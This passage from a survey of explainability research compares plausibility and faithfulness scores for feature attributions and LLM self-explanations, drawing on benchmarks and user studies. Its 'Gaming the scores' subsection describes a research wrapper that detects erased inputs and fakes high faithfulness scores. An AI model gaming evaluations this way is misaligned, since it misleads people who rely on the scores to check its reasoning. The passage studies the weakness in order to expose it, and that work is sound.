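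Developers could train a model to give self-explanations that match attributions, instead of choosing between the two. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* uses an attribution method to choose the word that the model learns to name. This only helps where attributions are more faithful than the model's own choice. The results of Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that they usually are on e-SNLI, but not always on MedicalBios.

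### Larger models and edited words

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested self-explanations by having models edit the text instead of masking words. They asked each model to change as few words as possible to flip its own answer, then ran it on the edited text to check whether the answer flipped. They measured plausibility as the share of edits that fell on words people had marked. They tested ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on ERASER's film reviews and a two-label version of e-SNLI.

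Larger models did better on both scores. On film reviews, averaged over three prompts, the smallest Llama changed its answer in about 4 per cent of cases and the largest in 89 per cent. The share of edits on marked words rose from 0.33 to 0.50. With the basic prompt, we calculate that the two scores have a rank correlation across the ten models of 0.83 on film reviews and 0.76 on e-SNLI, both above the 0.65 needed for significance.

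General competence may explain much of the correlation. A small model that can't write a coherent edit will do badly on both scores, however well it can identify the words that influenced its own decisions. A flip also depends on the words that the model inserts, so it is weaker evidence about the original words than a flip caused by masking. For example, replacing "dull" with "brilliant" could change a classifier's prediction even if "dull" had no effect on the original prediction.

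Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that makes the model list the words responsible for its answer before it edits them. This raised the average share of edits on marked words to 0.46, from 0.40 with the basic prompt. The published figures show a mixed effect on faithfulness, though the paper describes it as negative. The average flip rate was 63 per cent with the list and 62 per cent without, and it rose in 11 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The average with the list was lower than the 65 per cent that the models achieved when they could see their original answer in the conversation.

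For the three largest Qwen models, though, listing the words first consistently made the edits more human-like and the flips less frequent on both datasets. With the 32-billion-parameter model on film reviews, the share of edits on marked words rose from 0.43 to 0.60, while the flip rate fell from 92 to 82 per cent. More plausible models therefore tended to be more faithful, but for these large models, the prompt that made edits more plausible also made them less faithful.

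## Errors in the scores themselves

Some of the gap between plausibility and faithfulness scores could come from how researchers measure them. Faithfulness scores depend on how a model handles damaged texts, and plausibility scores depend on human markings that are often incomplete.

### Erased texts are unlike the training data

An erasure test that masks half the words of a film review gives the classifier a text that no reviewer would write. Researchers call such inputs out of distribution because they don't resemble the model's training data. The classifier still returns a probability, but its training did little to determine what that probability should be.

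Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an extreme example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. A developer trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then tests its explanations by replacing the word with a mask token. The test compares the model's output for each word with its output for a lone mask token, which never occurred in the sentiment training data. The output for that token depends largely on the model's random starting weights and training settings. Retraining with another random seed could therefore change the faithfulness scores even if the model learned the same thing about every word.

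Hase and colleagues object that erasure scores partly reflect accidents of training, whereas people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. Carton and colleagues saw something similar on FEVER, where the sufficiency of human rationales kept changing between rounds of training after the model's accuracy had settled. Another common complaint about erasure is that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the input looked strange. Hase and colleagues don't accept this for a single trained model, since replacing the words plainly changed its output.

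As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose training models on erased texts as well as the originals. They added a copy of every text to each training batch, with 50 to 95 per cent of the copy's words replaced and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and made the models much more robust to erasure. The remedy requires training the model, so it doesn't help anyone who has to explain an existing one.

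### The replacement value can change the ranking

An erasure test has to replace what it removes with something, and the choice of replacement favours some methods over others. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) points out that a fixed replacement token favours words whose meaning is far from that token.

Even in a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, which pixel matters more depends on how the pixels are changed. Suppose one pixel has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.9, and another has a weight of 3 and a value of 0.1. Setting each pixel to zero changes the output by 0.9 and 0.3, so the first matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each changes the output by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the second matters more. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) study the deletion score, which measures how fast the output falls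 as one replaces the highest-ranked pixels. They prove that for a linear model, input×gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion are among the optimal methods when the replacement is zero, while saliency and SmoothGrad are among the optimal methods when noise is added.

Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, replacing pixels with noise, average values or shuffled pixels, among other replacements. Rankings by deletion changed greatly with the replacement. Rankings by insertion, which starts from a fully replaced image and restores the important pixels first, were much more stable. But about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, so a stable ranking may only show how the classifier handles such images.

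They found no standard replacement that both removed information well and kept images close to the training data. Filling the erased area with realistic content from a generative model doesn't solve this. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generative model will probably replace the erased snow with more snow, and the snow will wrongly appear unimportant. Picard and colleagues instead construct a separate replacement image for each classifier that brings activity in the classifier's second-to-last layer close to zero. This image balances the two goals better than the standard replacements do.

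Text has the same difficulty. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a second language model to write natural replacements for the erased tokens. Its rankings of attribution methods are consistent under this approach but differ significantly under other kinds of replacement. Natural replacements keep the text close to the training data, but a new word may carry the same information as the old one, as in the snow example.

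### A replacement that hides the differences

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared ways of removing image patches, using a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches of each scan in order of importance, 5 per cent at a time, and computed the area under the model's confidence curve, where lower is better. Their black and white replacements lay outside the range of intensities in the real scans. Attention masking avoids replacement values by excluding a patch from the network's computation. The table shows four of the gradient-based methods.

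| Method | Black | Minimum intensity of the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

All four methods are within 0.009 of the random baseline with black patches, but beat it by 0.095 to 0.176 with attention masking. A researcher who used only black patches would have concluded that none of the methods was faithful, and would have found no relationship between faithfulness and plausibility, however strong the true one was.

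Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, but their figures support a weaker claim. Gradient attention rollout leads with black patches and Grad-CAM leads with the minimum intensity, though the two are never more than 0.010 apart, which is within their margins of error. They come first and second in every column, and HiResCAM comes last. The classifier was only 57 per cent accurate, so the result may not carry over to more accurate models.

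Unlike attention inside a transformer, Grad-CAM explains a particular class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, its score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the last layer's attention at 0.407. Attention may therefore score as less faithful than gradient methods in other studies partly because it lacks information about the class. That is still a shortcoming for anyone who wants to know why the model chose one label over another.

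### Opposite orders from sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Even with a fixed replacement, two faithfulness scores can rank the same explanations differently. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a small example, which we rescale here to probabilities. A classifier gives its predicted label a probability of 1.00 on a text of four words. It gives the following probabilities when only two of the words remain:

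| Words kept | Probability |
|---|---|
| First and second | 0.05 |
| First and fourth | 0.25 |
| Second and third | 0.35 |
| Third and fourth | 0.30 |

Explanation A highlights the second and third words, and explanation B highlights the third and fourth. Keeping only the highlighted words lowers the probability by 0.65 for A and 0.70 for B, so A has the better sufficiency. Removing the highlighted words leaves the first and fourth words for A and lowers the probability by 0.75. For B, it leaves the first and second words and lowers the probability by 0.95, so B has the better comprehensiveness.

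This reversal can happen only if a word's effect on the probability depends on which other words are present, as is common in real models. If each word added a fixed amount, sufficiency and comprehensiveness would always sum to the drop in probability from the full text to an empty one, so for highlights of equal length, a better value on one would mean a better value on the other.

Both scores in the example are exactly right, so more careful measurement would not remove the conflict. Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation alone doesn't determine how to interpret it. A highlight could mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted words, or that those words are enough to produce it. A user has to decide which of these matters before choosing a score.

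Faithfulness scores conflict more sharply on real classifiers. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) used four methods to explain a CNN's classification of the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Occlusion was the best and LIME the worst by sufficiency, but they swapped places when scored by the share of words that must be erased to flip the label. For images, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that the scores they examined did not measure a single notion of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting several scores along with their disagreements.

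The correlation between plausibility and "faithfulness" therefore always depends on the faithfulness score used, which is why it varied so much in the comparison by Dhaini and colleagues.

### Rescaling the scores

The size of an erasure score also depends on how far the model's output can move. Carton and colleagues correct for this with what they call the null difference, the drop in probability when one erases the whole text:

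$$n = m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j .$$

With sufficiency defined as a drop in probability, their two normalised scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\text{comprehensiveness}}{n}, \qquad \text{sufficiency}_{\text{norm}} = 1 - \frac{\text{sufficiency}}{n},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1, with higher values better for both. The harmless Wikipedia comment from the previous section shows the effect. Its empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.03, which looks almost perfect. But an empty rationale is the same as an empty text, so $n$ is also 0.03 and the normalised sufficiency is 0.

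Other limits vary too. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, compare two linear models that each output 1 when all four of their inputs are present and 0 when none is. The first has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second has 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. In both cases the weights are a perfect explanation. Removing the inputs in order of importance and averaging the drops gives

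$$\frac{0.4+0.7+0.9+1.0}{4} = 0.75, \qquad \frac{0.7+0.9+1.0+1.0}{4} = 0.90 .$$

The second model gets a better comprehensiveness score only because it relies on fewer inputs. Dividing by the null difference wouldn't correct this, because that difference is 1 for both models.

Their solution is to search, for each text, for the removal orders that give the highest and lowest averages, $U$ and $L$, and to report $(\text{score} - L)/(U - L)$. The limits vary a lot. On short restaurant and business reviews, $U$ averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so an unadjusted score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Trying every order is impossible for longer texts, and an approximate search took about a minute for a 100-token text.

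Rescaling can't reorder the methods on a single text, because they all share the same limits. It can reorder them only when their scores are averaged over many texts. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues tested eight methods on twelve language models and found that this rarely happened. The Kendall correlations between the rankings of methods before and after rescaling were 0.81 to 0.99, depending on the dataset and score. For rankings of models, the correlations were as low as 0.25.

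This flaw therefore has little effect on comparisons of methods on one classifier, such as those from ERASER or Atanasova and colleagues, but it is a serious problem for conclusions about which *model* has more faithful explanations. Some differences between models are real, however. For two classifiers of long business reviews, the best method's comprehensiveness still differed after normalisation, at 0.75 on one and 0.44 on the other.

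### Can the scores recognise a random explanation?

Chan, Kong and Liang make the best case for the standard scores. Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real model, but an explanation with random importance values is almost certainly worse than one from an attribution method. For each faithfulness score, they measured diagnosticity, which is how often the attribution method's explanation scores better than a random one paired with it. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers.

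| Faithfulness score | BERT | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Share of words to erase before the label flips | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether erasing the top word flips the label | 8.1% | 10.5% |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency had the highest averages of the six scores tested and needed at most five extra runs of the model per text. The last score in the table performs poorly because erasing one word rarely changes the label, so most pairs tie.

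These results show that the standard scores contain real information about the model. But comparison with random values is a weak test, because a score could pass it and still rank LIME and integrated gradients in the wrong order. The real explanations also included LIME and occlusion, which have a built-in advantage on erasure scores.

Zhao and Aletras (2023) used the same test to support soft erasure in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*. They scale importance scores so that they can be used as probabilities. For soft comprehensiveness, they delete each coordinate of word $i$'s embedding with probability $a_i$, the word's scaled importance. For soft sufficiency, they keep each coordinate with that probability. Averaged over four datasets and five methods, soft comprehensiveness identified the real explanation 52.9 per cent of the time, compared with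 39.4 per cent for the ordinary version. The figures for sufficiency were 46.2 and 34.9 per cent.

Soft erasure improves the results here, but only to a level close to chance. The low figures for the ordinary scores also conflict with those of Chan, Kong and Liang. For BERT on film review sentences, comprehensiveness identified the real explanation 75 per cent of the time in their study and 41 per cent in Zhao and Aletras's. One possible reason is that Zhao and Aletras set negative drops to zero, which creates ties, and a tie counts as a failure. Another is that they tested attention and gradient methods instead of LIME and occlusion. Nobody has checked which difference explains the gap.

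Soft scores depend on the scale of the importance values. A method that gave every word a value of 0.9 would delete 90 per cent of the text in the comprehensiveness test and keep 90 per cent in the sufficiency test, so it would do well on both without distinguishing between words. A fair comparison requires all methods' values to be on the same scale.

### Gaming the scores

The difference between normal and erased texts also makes it possible to manipulate the scores deliberately. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) put a wrapper around an ordinary BERT classifier. A second network detects whether an input is an original text, the highlighted words alone, or the text without them. The wrapper passes on the classifier's normal output for an original text, outputs full confidence in the predicted label for the highlighted words alone,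 and outputs no confidence in that label for the text without them.

The wrapped classifier produces the same labels and explanations as the original, but its faithfulness scores are much higher. On ERASER's film reviews, the comprehensiveness score for attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above what attention (0.18), integrated gradients (0.26) and LIME (0.38) scored on the original classifier.

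Hsia and colleagues show that a model can satisfy a faithfulness test that erases highlighted words by treating erased texts as a special case, without changing how it reads normal ones. There is no sign that anyone has done this in the comparisons of attribution methods, and it couldn't explain why two methods differ on the same unmodified classifier. The result matters more for models that researchers train to be faithful. UNIREX, for example, trains a classifier to lose the correct answer when its highlighted words are missing.

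### Errors in the human markings

Plausibility scores use the human rationale as the correct answer, but people often mark different words. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports that agreement between HateXplain annotators about which words justified a label was only 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On a Portuguese dataset of offensive Instagram comments, two experts reached 0.62. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) reports low agreement even between legal experts who marked the decisive passages in 76 pairings of a case with an article of the European Convention on Human Rights.

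Researchers usually combine annotators' marks by majority vote, which discards words that only one person marked. How the marks are combined can affect which explanation looks more plausible. *Disagreeing Rationales* trained one classifier's attention on words that a majority had marked and another's on words that anyone had marked. On HateXplain, the first had a higher token F1 (0.651 against 0.612), but the second had a slightly larger area under the precision-recall curve (0.764 against 0.753). Each classifier was trained only once, so the smaller difference could be due to chance.

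Another error arises when the model predicts the wrong label. People marked reasons for the correct label, so Chan and colleagues call plausibility scores in the UNIREX study noisy when the model predicts any other label. This affects many texts, since BERT classifiers get about 30 per cent of HateXplain posts wrong. If a model classifies a harmless post as hateful, a faithful explanation should highlight the words that led to that prediction, and those words won't be in the human rationale. The error therefore lowers the plausibility scores of faithful explanations in particular, so it isn't purely random.

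Incomplete marking, as in ERASER's film reviews, has a similar effect. Suppose a review contains ten words of good evidence and the annotator marked four of them at random. A method that ranks all ten first has made no mistakes, but we calculate its average precision at only about 0.53. The order of the methods doesn't change if they all lose equally, but if annotators tend to stop after the first clear phrase, methods that favour early or obvious words gain an unfair advantage.

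Very short rationales make plausibility scores unstable. When people marked a single word, average precision is 1 if the method ranks that word first and 0.5 if it ranks it second, so a tiny change in importance values can halve the score. When they marked nothing, recall is undefined because it divides by zero. In WikiAttack, rationales cover on average less than 5 per cent of the words in a harmless comment and 35 per cent in a personal attack. In e-SNLI, they cover 16 per cent for neutral pairs and nearly 40 per cent for entailment pairs. An average over all texts therefore mixes long rationales, which are easier to match by chance, with short ones.

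### What noise does to a correlation

Random errors in either score make a relationship between them look weaker than it is. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences and would show up again in an independent repeat of the measurement. If $\rho_P$ and $\rho_F$ are the reliabilities of the plausibility and faithfulness scores, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{\rho_P\,\rho_F}.$$

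If the true correlation is 0.8 and each score has a reliability of 0.5, the expected observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4. This formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated, and it holds only approximately for rank correlations.

Random error matters less when researchers compare methods than when they compare single texts, because comparisons of methods use averages over hundreds or thousands of texts, and averaging reduces random error. If the score on a single text had a reliability of only 0.05, an average over 1,000 texts would have a reliability of 0.98. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that affect every text in the same direction, such as those caused by a poor replacement value. It also helps little when the methods barely differ, as with the plausibility scores in the study by Dhaini and colleagues.

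Comparisons of individual texts have no such protection. Tomsett and colleagues used reliability tests from psychology to check whether a faithfulness score ranks attribution methods in the same order from one image to the next, and found that the scores can be unreliable in this sense. This weakens the finding by Basu and Chakraborty that plausibility and faithfulness were uncorrelated across e-SNLI texts. Their samples were probably large enough to detect an observed correlation of 0.14. If both scores had a reliability of 0.5, that would correspond to a true correlation of 0.28, so they would probably have detected a strong relationship. If both reliabilities were 0.1, even a perfect correlation would appear as 0.1, and they could have missed it.

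### What noise can and cannot explain

Noise can explain many of the weak correlations, especially combined with the small number of methods. If the expected correlation is 0.4 and a study compares five methods, the observed correlation will be negative about a quarter of the time. The mix of positive and negative values among the five weaker variants that Atanasova and colleagues tested is therefore compatible with a moderate positive relationship.

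Unrelated errors in the two scores shrink their correlation towards zero, but they don't make a positive correlation reliably negative or produce a large reversal that recurs in every training run. On the CNN for tweets, one score favoured Shapley sampling and the other favoured guided backpropagation. Both gaps were more than ten times the variation between runs, so random error is not a credible explanation. Systematic error remains possible because the faithfulness score depends on a single choice of replacement, and only a repeat with other replacements could show whether that choice caused the reversal.

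Plausibility and faithfulness also diverge in ways that don't depend on which words a test erases. The untuned Llama-2 named plausible words even though masking both sentences hardly ever changed its answer. With a planted shortcut, such as the articles in the beer reviews, a faithful explanation has to highlight the cue that a plausible one must leave out. Plausibility and faithfulness would still differ in such cases even if better annotation and erasure tests made the scores more accurate.

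## Choosing a method by how convincing it looks

Developers often choose an attribution method because its explanations look right. Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, cite a study in which 8 of 25 machine-learning practitioners did so. Researchers also often use plausibility to evaluate new methods. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* reviews 181 papers that proposed a new explanation method and tested it quantitatively. Plausibility was the most common of the review's twelve criteria, used in 68 of these papers.

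We use the scores that Atanasova and colleagues published to measure how much faithfulness is lost by choosing a method this way. For each of their nine combinations of classifier and dataset, we take the variant with the highest mean average precision and compare its masking score (lower is better) with the best that any variant reached. The last column gives the average gap from that best score when a variant is picked at random.

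| Classifier and dataset | Most plausible variant | Its masking score | Best masking score | Cost | Cost of a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI | Input×gradient, L2 | 37.05 | 37.05 | 0 | 9.7 |
| BERT, reviews | Input×gradient, L2 | 50.22 | 49.05 | 1.17 | 9.2 |
| BERT, tweets | Input×gradient, L2 | 37.04 | 37.04 | 0 | 9.1 |
| CNN, e-SNLI | Three-way tie: both saliency variants, guided backprop. L2 | 34.16–34.26 | 31.55 | 2.61–2.71 | 11.9 |
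| CNN, reviews | LIME | 59.09 | 49.04 | 10.05 | 7.1 |
| CNN, tweets | Saliency, mean | 35.70 | 35.60 | 0.10 | 13.7 |
| LSTM, e-SNLI | Input×gradient, L2 | 37.95 | 37.95 | 0 | 7.0 |
| LSTM, reviews | Input×gradient, L2 | 36.03 | 35.87 | 0.16 | 4.9 |
| LSTM, tweets | Tie: both saliency variants | 37.20–37.23 | 36.75 | 0.45–0.48 | 8.4 |

The calculation is missing two plausibility scores for guided backpropagation on the LSTM, one for the mean version on e-SNLI and one for the L2 version on tweets. Including them is unlikely to change the result, because the L2 version is within 0.5 points of the best masking score on tweets, and the mean version is never the most plausible variant in the other eight rows.

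Choosing the method with the highest plausibility score loses less than 3 points of faithfulness in eight of the nine rows. The average loss is 1.6 points, compared with 9.0 for a random pick, so choosing this way seems to work quite well on these classifiers.

Choosing by plausibility works only because, in the eight good rows, the most plausible variant is always one of the four gradient variants that lead on faithfulness. If we remove those four and choose among the rest, choosing by plausibility loses 5.6 points on average, compared with 6.0 for choosing at random. A developer whose software offers only perturbation methods and badly aggregated gradients would gain almost nothing from looking at plausibility.

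In the ninth row, the CNN on film reviews, the variant with the highest plausibility score is LIME, which is 10 points worse than the best variant and almost 10 points worse than the random baseline of 49.26. The exact gap between the two variants is uncertain because their masking scores have standard deviations of 6 to 8 points across the five training runs. The plausibility scores don't predict this poor result. LIME's plausibility is low, at 0.125, but the LSTM's highest score on the same reviews is even lower, at 0.110, and the variant with that score is only 0.16 points worse than the best. LIME leads the next variant in plausibility by just 0.004, but the leads on the other two review classifiers are no larger.

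A small loss in faithfulness also doesn't mean that the chosen method is good. For BERT on film reviews, the most plausible variant has more than twice the plausibility of a random ranking (0.193 against 0.079), but its masking score is slightly worse than the random baseline. Even the variant with the best masking score barely beats that baseline, so it may have been right to use none of the nine, and a developer couldn't learn that from plausibility scores.

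### Convincing explanations of wrong predictions

Some explanations look convincing but contain no information about the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the maps from some popular methods did not depend on what the model had learned or on its training data. They compared these methods to edge detectors, which trace the outlines in a picture without any training. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird", however the classifier chose that label.

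People don't seem to notice when a saliency map misleads them. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used these maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to an image classifier. They were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

Jin and colleagues worry most about plausible explanations of wrong predictions, which they call misleading explanations. A method that makes all explanations more plausible makes these more plausible too. They prove that if an explanation's plausibility is unrelated to whether the prediction is correct, a person working with the model can't be more accurate than the better of the two alone.

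A simplified version shows why. Let the model have accuracy $a_M$ and the person accuracy $a_H$. The person accepts a fraction $\alpha$ of the model's correct predictions and a fraction $\beta$ of its wrong ones, and otherwise decides alone. If the person's own accuracy doesn't depend on whether the model is right, the accuracy of the pair is

$$T = a_M\,\alpha + a_H\big[a_M(1-\alpha) + (1-a_M)(1-\beta)\big].$$

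Take a model that is right 80 per cent of the time and a person who is right 70 per cent of the time. If the person accepts 90 per cent of predictions regardless of whether they are correct, the pair reaches 79 per cent. More persuasive explanations that raise acceptance to 99 per cent bring this to 79.9 per cent, so the person has merely become a rubber stamp. If the person instead accepts 95 per cent of the correct predictions and only half of the wrong ones, the pair reaches 85.8 per cent. When the model is the more accurate of the two, the pair beats it only if

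$$\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha} > \frac{a_M/(1-a_M)}{a_H/(1-a_H)},$$

which in this example means rejecting wrong predictions at least 1.7 times as often as correct ones. What helps is a *difference* in plausibility between correct and wrong predictions. An average plausibility score doesn't measure that difference, and an earlier study by the same group found none for the methods it tested on two medical imaging tasks.

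Jin and colleagues' evidence that plausible explanations persuade people comes from 35 neurosurgeons, who graded brain tumours on MRI scans. Each surgeon made a first judgement, saw the model's prediction with a heat map, rated from 0 to 10 how well the map matched their clinical judgement, and then made a final decision. The average rating was 6.45 when the final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 when it didn't. The analysis adjusted for how easy each scan was but not for the surgeon's first judgement, so surgeons who had already reached the same diagnosis as the model may have rated its heat map higher for that reason. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that agreeing with a model isn't the same as accepting its advice.

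They also compared 16 attribution methods on a brain tumour classifier and found that the more plausible methods produced more misleading explanations. This is largely expected, since an explanation has to be plausible to count as misleading. It still matters when choosing a method, because it means the gain in plausibility wasn't confined to correct predictions. The methods also differed in faithfulness, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen among equally faithful ones. A method's plausibility may not carry over to another task either, since the plausibility scores of twelve methods for brain tumours and knee injuries were only moderately correlated.

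Jacovi and Goldberg go further and call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. People explain things for purposes such as teaching, checking someone's reasoning, assigning blame and persuading. Persuasion serves the person giving the explanation, but someone who receives an explanation of a model's decision wants to understand the decision, not be persuaded to accept it. If developers optimise explanations to persuade, their interests differ from the user's, and when the model is wrong, Jacovi and Goldberg liken the result to a lie rather than an innocent mistake.

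This argument applies most directly to developers who train explanations to look human, as in the experiments described earlier. A developer who picks the nicest-looking of nine existing methods does something milder, probably without meaning to deceive, but the user ends up in much the same position. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani in which explanations that hid a bail model's unfairness increased 47 law students' trust in the model.

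### When agreement with people is useful

The simplest argument for plausibility is that an explanation nobody understands is useless. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats plausibility as a prerequisite for intelligibility, and intelligibility as a prerequisite for usefulness. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls plausibility necessary for every purpose an explanation can have.

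Jin and colleagues accept that plausible features make an explanation easier to follow, but they show that adding information can do the same, so plausibility isn't strictly necessary. Their example is a classifier that relies on the flowers in a picture to tell bees from flies. A heat map over a few petals is baffling, but a caption saying that the classifier responded to the flower makes it clear, even though no one would accept a flower as a reason to call an insect a bee.

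A better argument is that many users don't want to know how the model works. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that the users it studied never said they wanted to understand how the algorithm works, and suggests that they may gain more from explanations that fit their context and existing knowledge. It doesn't consider that fit sufficient, because an explanation can make sense to a user and still be unfaithful, factually false or invalid in the relevant field.

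For some tasks, agreement with experts is the only goal. In clinical coding, for example, highlights can serve as a search tool that leads the coder to a passage supporting the code. It hardly matters whether the model used that passage, because the coder will read it and decide. Overlap with the passages that professional coders marked is therefore a sensible way to score the highlights. They become a problem only if the hospital also presents them as an explanation of how the software reached its suggestion.

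Implausible explanations can also help reveal a model's errors. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, point out that a nonsensical explanation for labelling a post as misinformation may hint that the label is wrong. This works only if the method can produce nonsensical explanations when the model is wrong, so a developer who selects methods for always looking sensible loses this warning.

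### Studies with users

If the aim is to help people, researchers can measure the help directly. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) did this in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, with 320 lay users and photographs from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 mostly familiar categories, and Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. Each user saw a photograph with an image classifier's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was correct. A third of the images had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to fool the classifier.

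Each group of users saw a different kind of explanation. One group saw attribution maps from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. Another saw attribution maps from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small region that best supports the label. A third group saw maps from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture without using the classifier. The table gives the users' average accuracy in per cent.

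| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Eye-catching object | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three similar training images with that label | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly in how much they helped users, even though the eye-catching-object maps contain no information about the classifier. Those maps are about as plausible as a map can be, since they highlight the object in the picture. On the dog images, users of extremal perturbation did significantly worse than users without an explanation. The heat maps often covered a broad part of the dog's body without singling out a feature that distinguishes the breed, and on the adversarial images users with explanations tended to accept the wrong label.

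The heat maps appear more helpful on unaltered images when the results are weighted by how often each kind of image occurs in practice. On ImageNet, accepting a label whenever the classifier's confidence was high enough gave an accuracy of 80.79 per cent. People who saw the confidence reached 84.79 per cent, and heat maps raised this to as much as 88.77 per cent. On the dog images, people with heat maps did worse than the confidence rule alone.

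Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether three common automatic scores predicted which maps would help users. All three measure overlap with a box that people had drawn around the object, so they are plausibility scores. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, their correlations with users' accuracy were 0.15 to 0.22. For the other three combinations of method and dataset, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often made the right decision with a map that missed the object almost completely, presumably because they could see the object themselves.

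These correlations compare single images, some of which only two users saw with a given map, so noise must have weakened them. They also cover only images that the classifier got right, where a user just had to say yes. The result is good evidence that box overlap is a poor guide to which individual maps help, but we can infer little from it about whether a more plausible *method* would help more.

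Faithfulness scores have not done better. Colin and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, showed people a classifier's decisions with explanations and asked them to predict its decisions on new images. Attribution methods helped on two of three datasets. A method's deletion score predicted its usefulness poorly, and the relationship may even have been negative. On one dataset the simplest maps helped most. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which presents the same experiments, adds that people predicted the classifier less well with maps that contained no information about it than with no maps. If looking reasonable were enough, those maps should have helped. The result differs from the ImageNet one because here users had to understand the classifier, not the picture.

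Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) had found something similar in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Saliency maps helped people learn about particular features the network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output on new images.

All these studies use photographs, so people can rely on what they see. Baer, Zhang and colleagues removed that option in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) by showing 200 people jagged curves whose class depended on a small peak or valley hidden among random ones of similar size. A heat map marked the decisive region, and the researchers made the map less correct by shifting it sideways. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, people predicted the class of 20 new curves and described the rule.

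| Overlap of the heat map with the decisive region | Correct predictions | People who named the right feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing gives 50 per cent, so the heat maps were almost useless once 30 per cent of the highlighted area was in the wrong place. The difference between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive. Faithfulness evidently matters when people have no other information, but small differences in a faithfulness score may not affect them. This could be one reason why the studies with photographs found so little.

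In the same experiment, Baer and colleagues asked participants to rate the explanations. The ratings were related to how well people predicted the classes only when the heat maps were fully correct, so satisfaction with a less correct map was not a reliable sign of understanding. The classes came from a formula rather than a trained model. This gave the researchers exact control, but the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be with real attributions.

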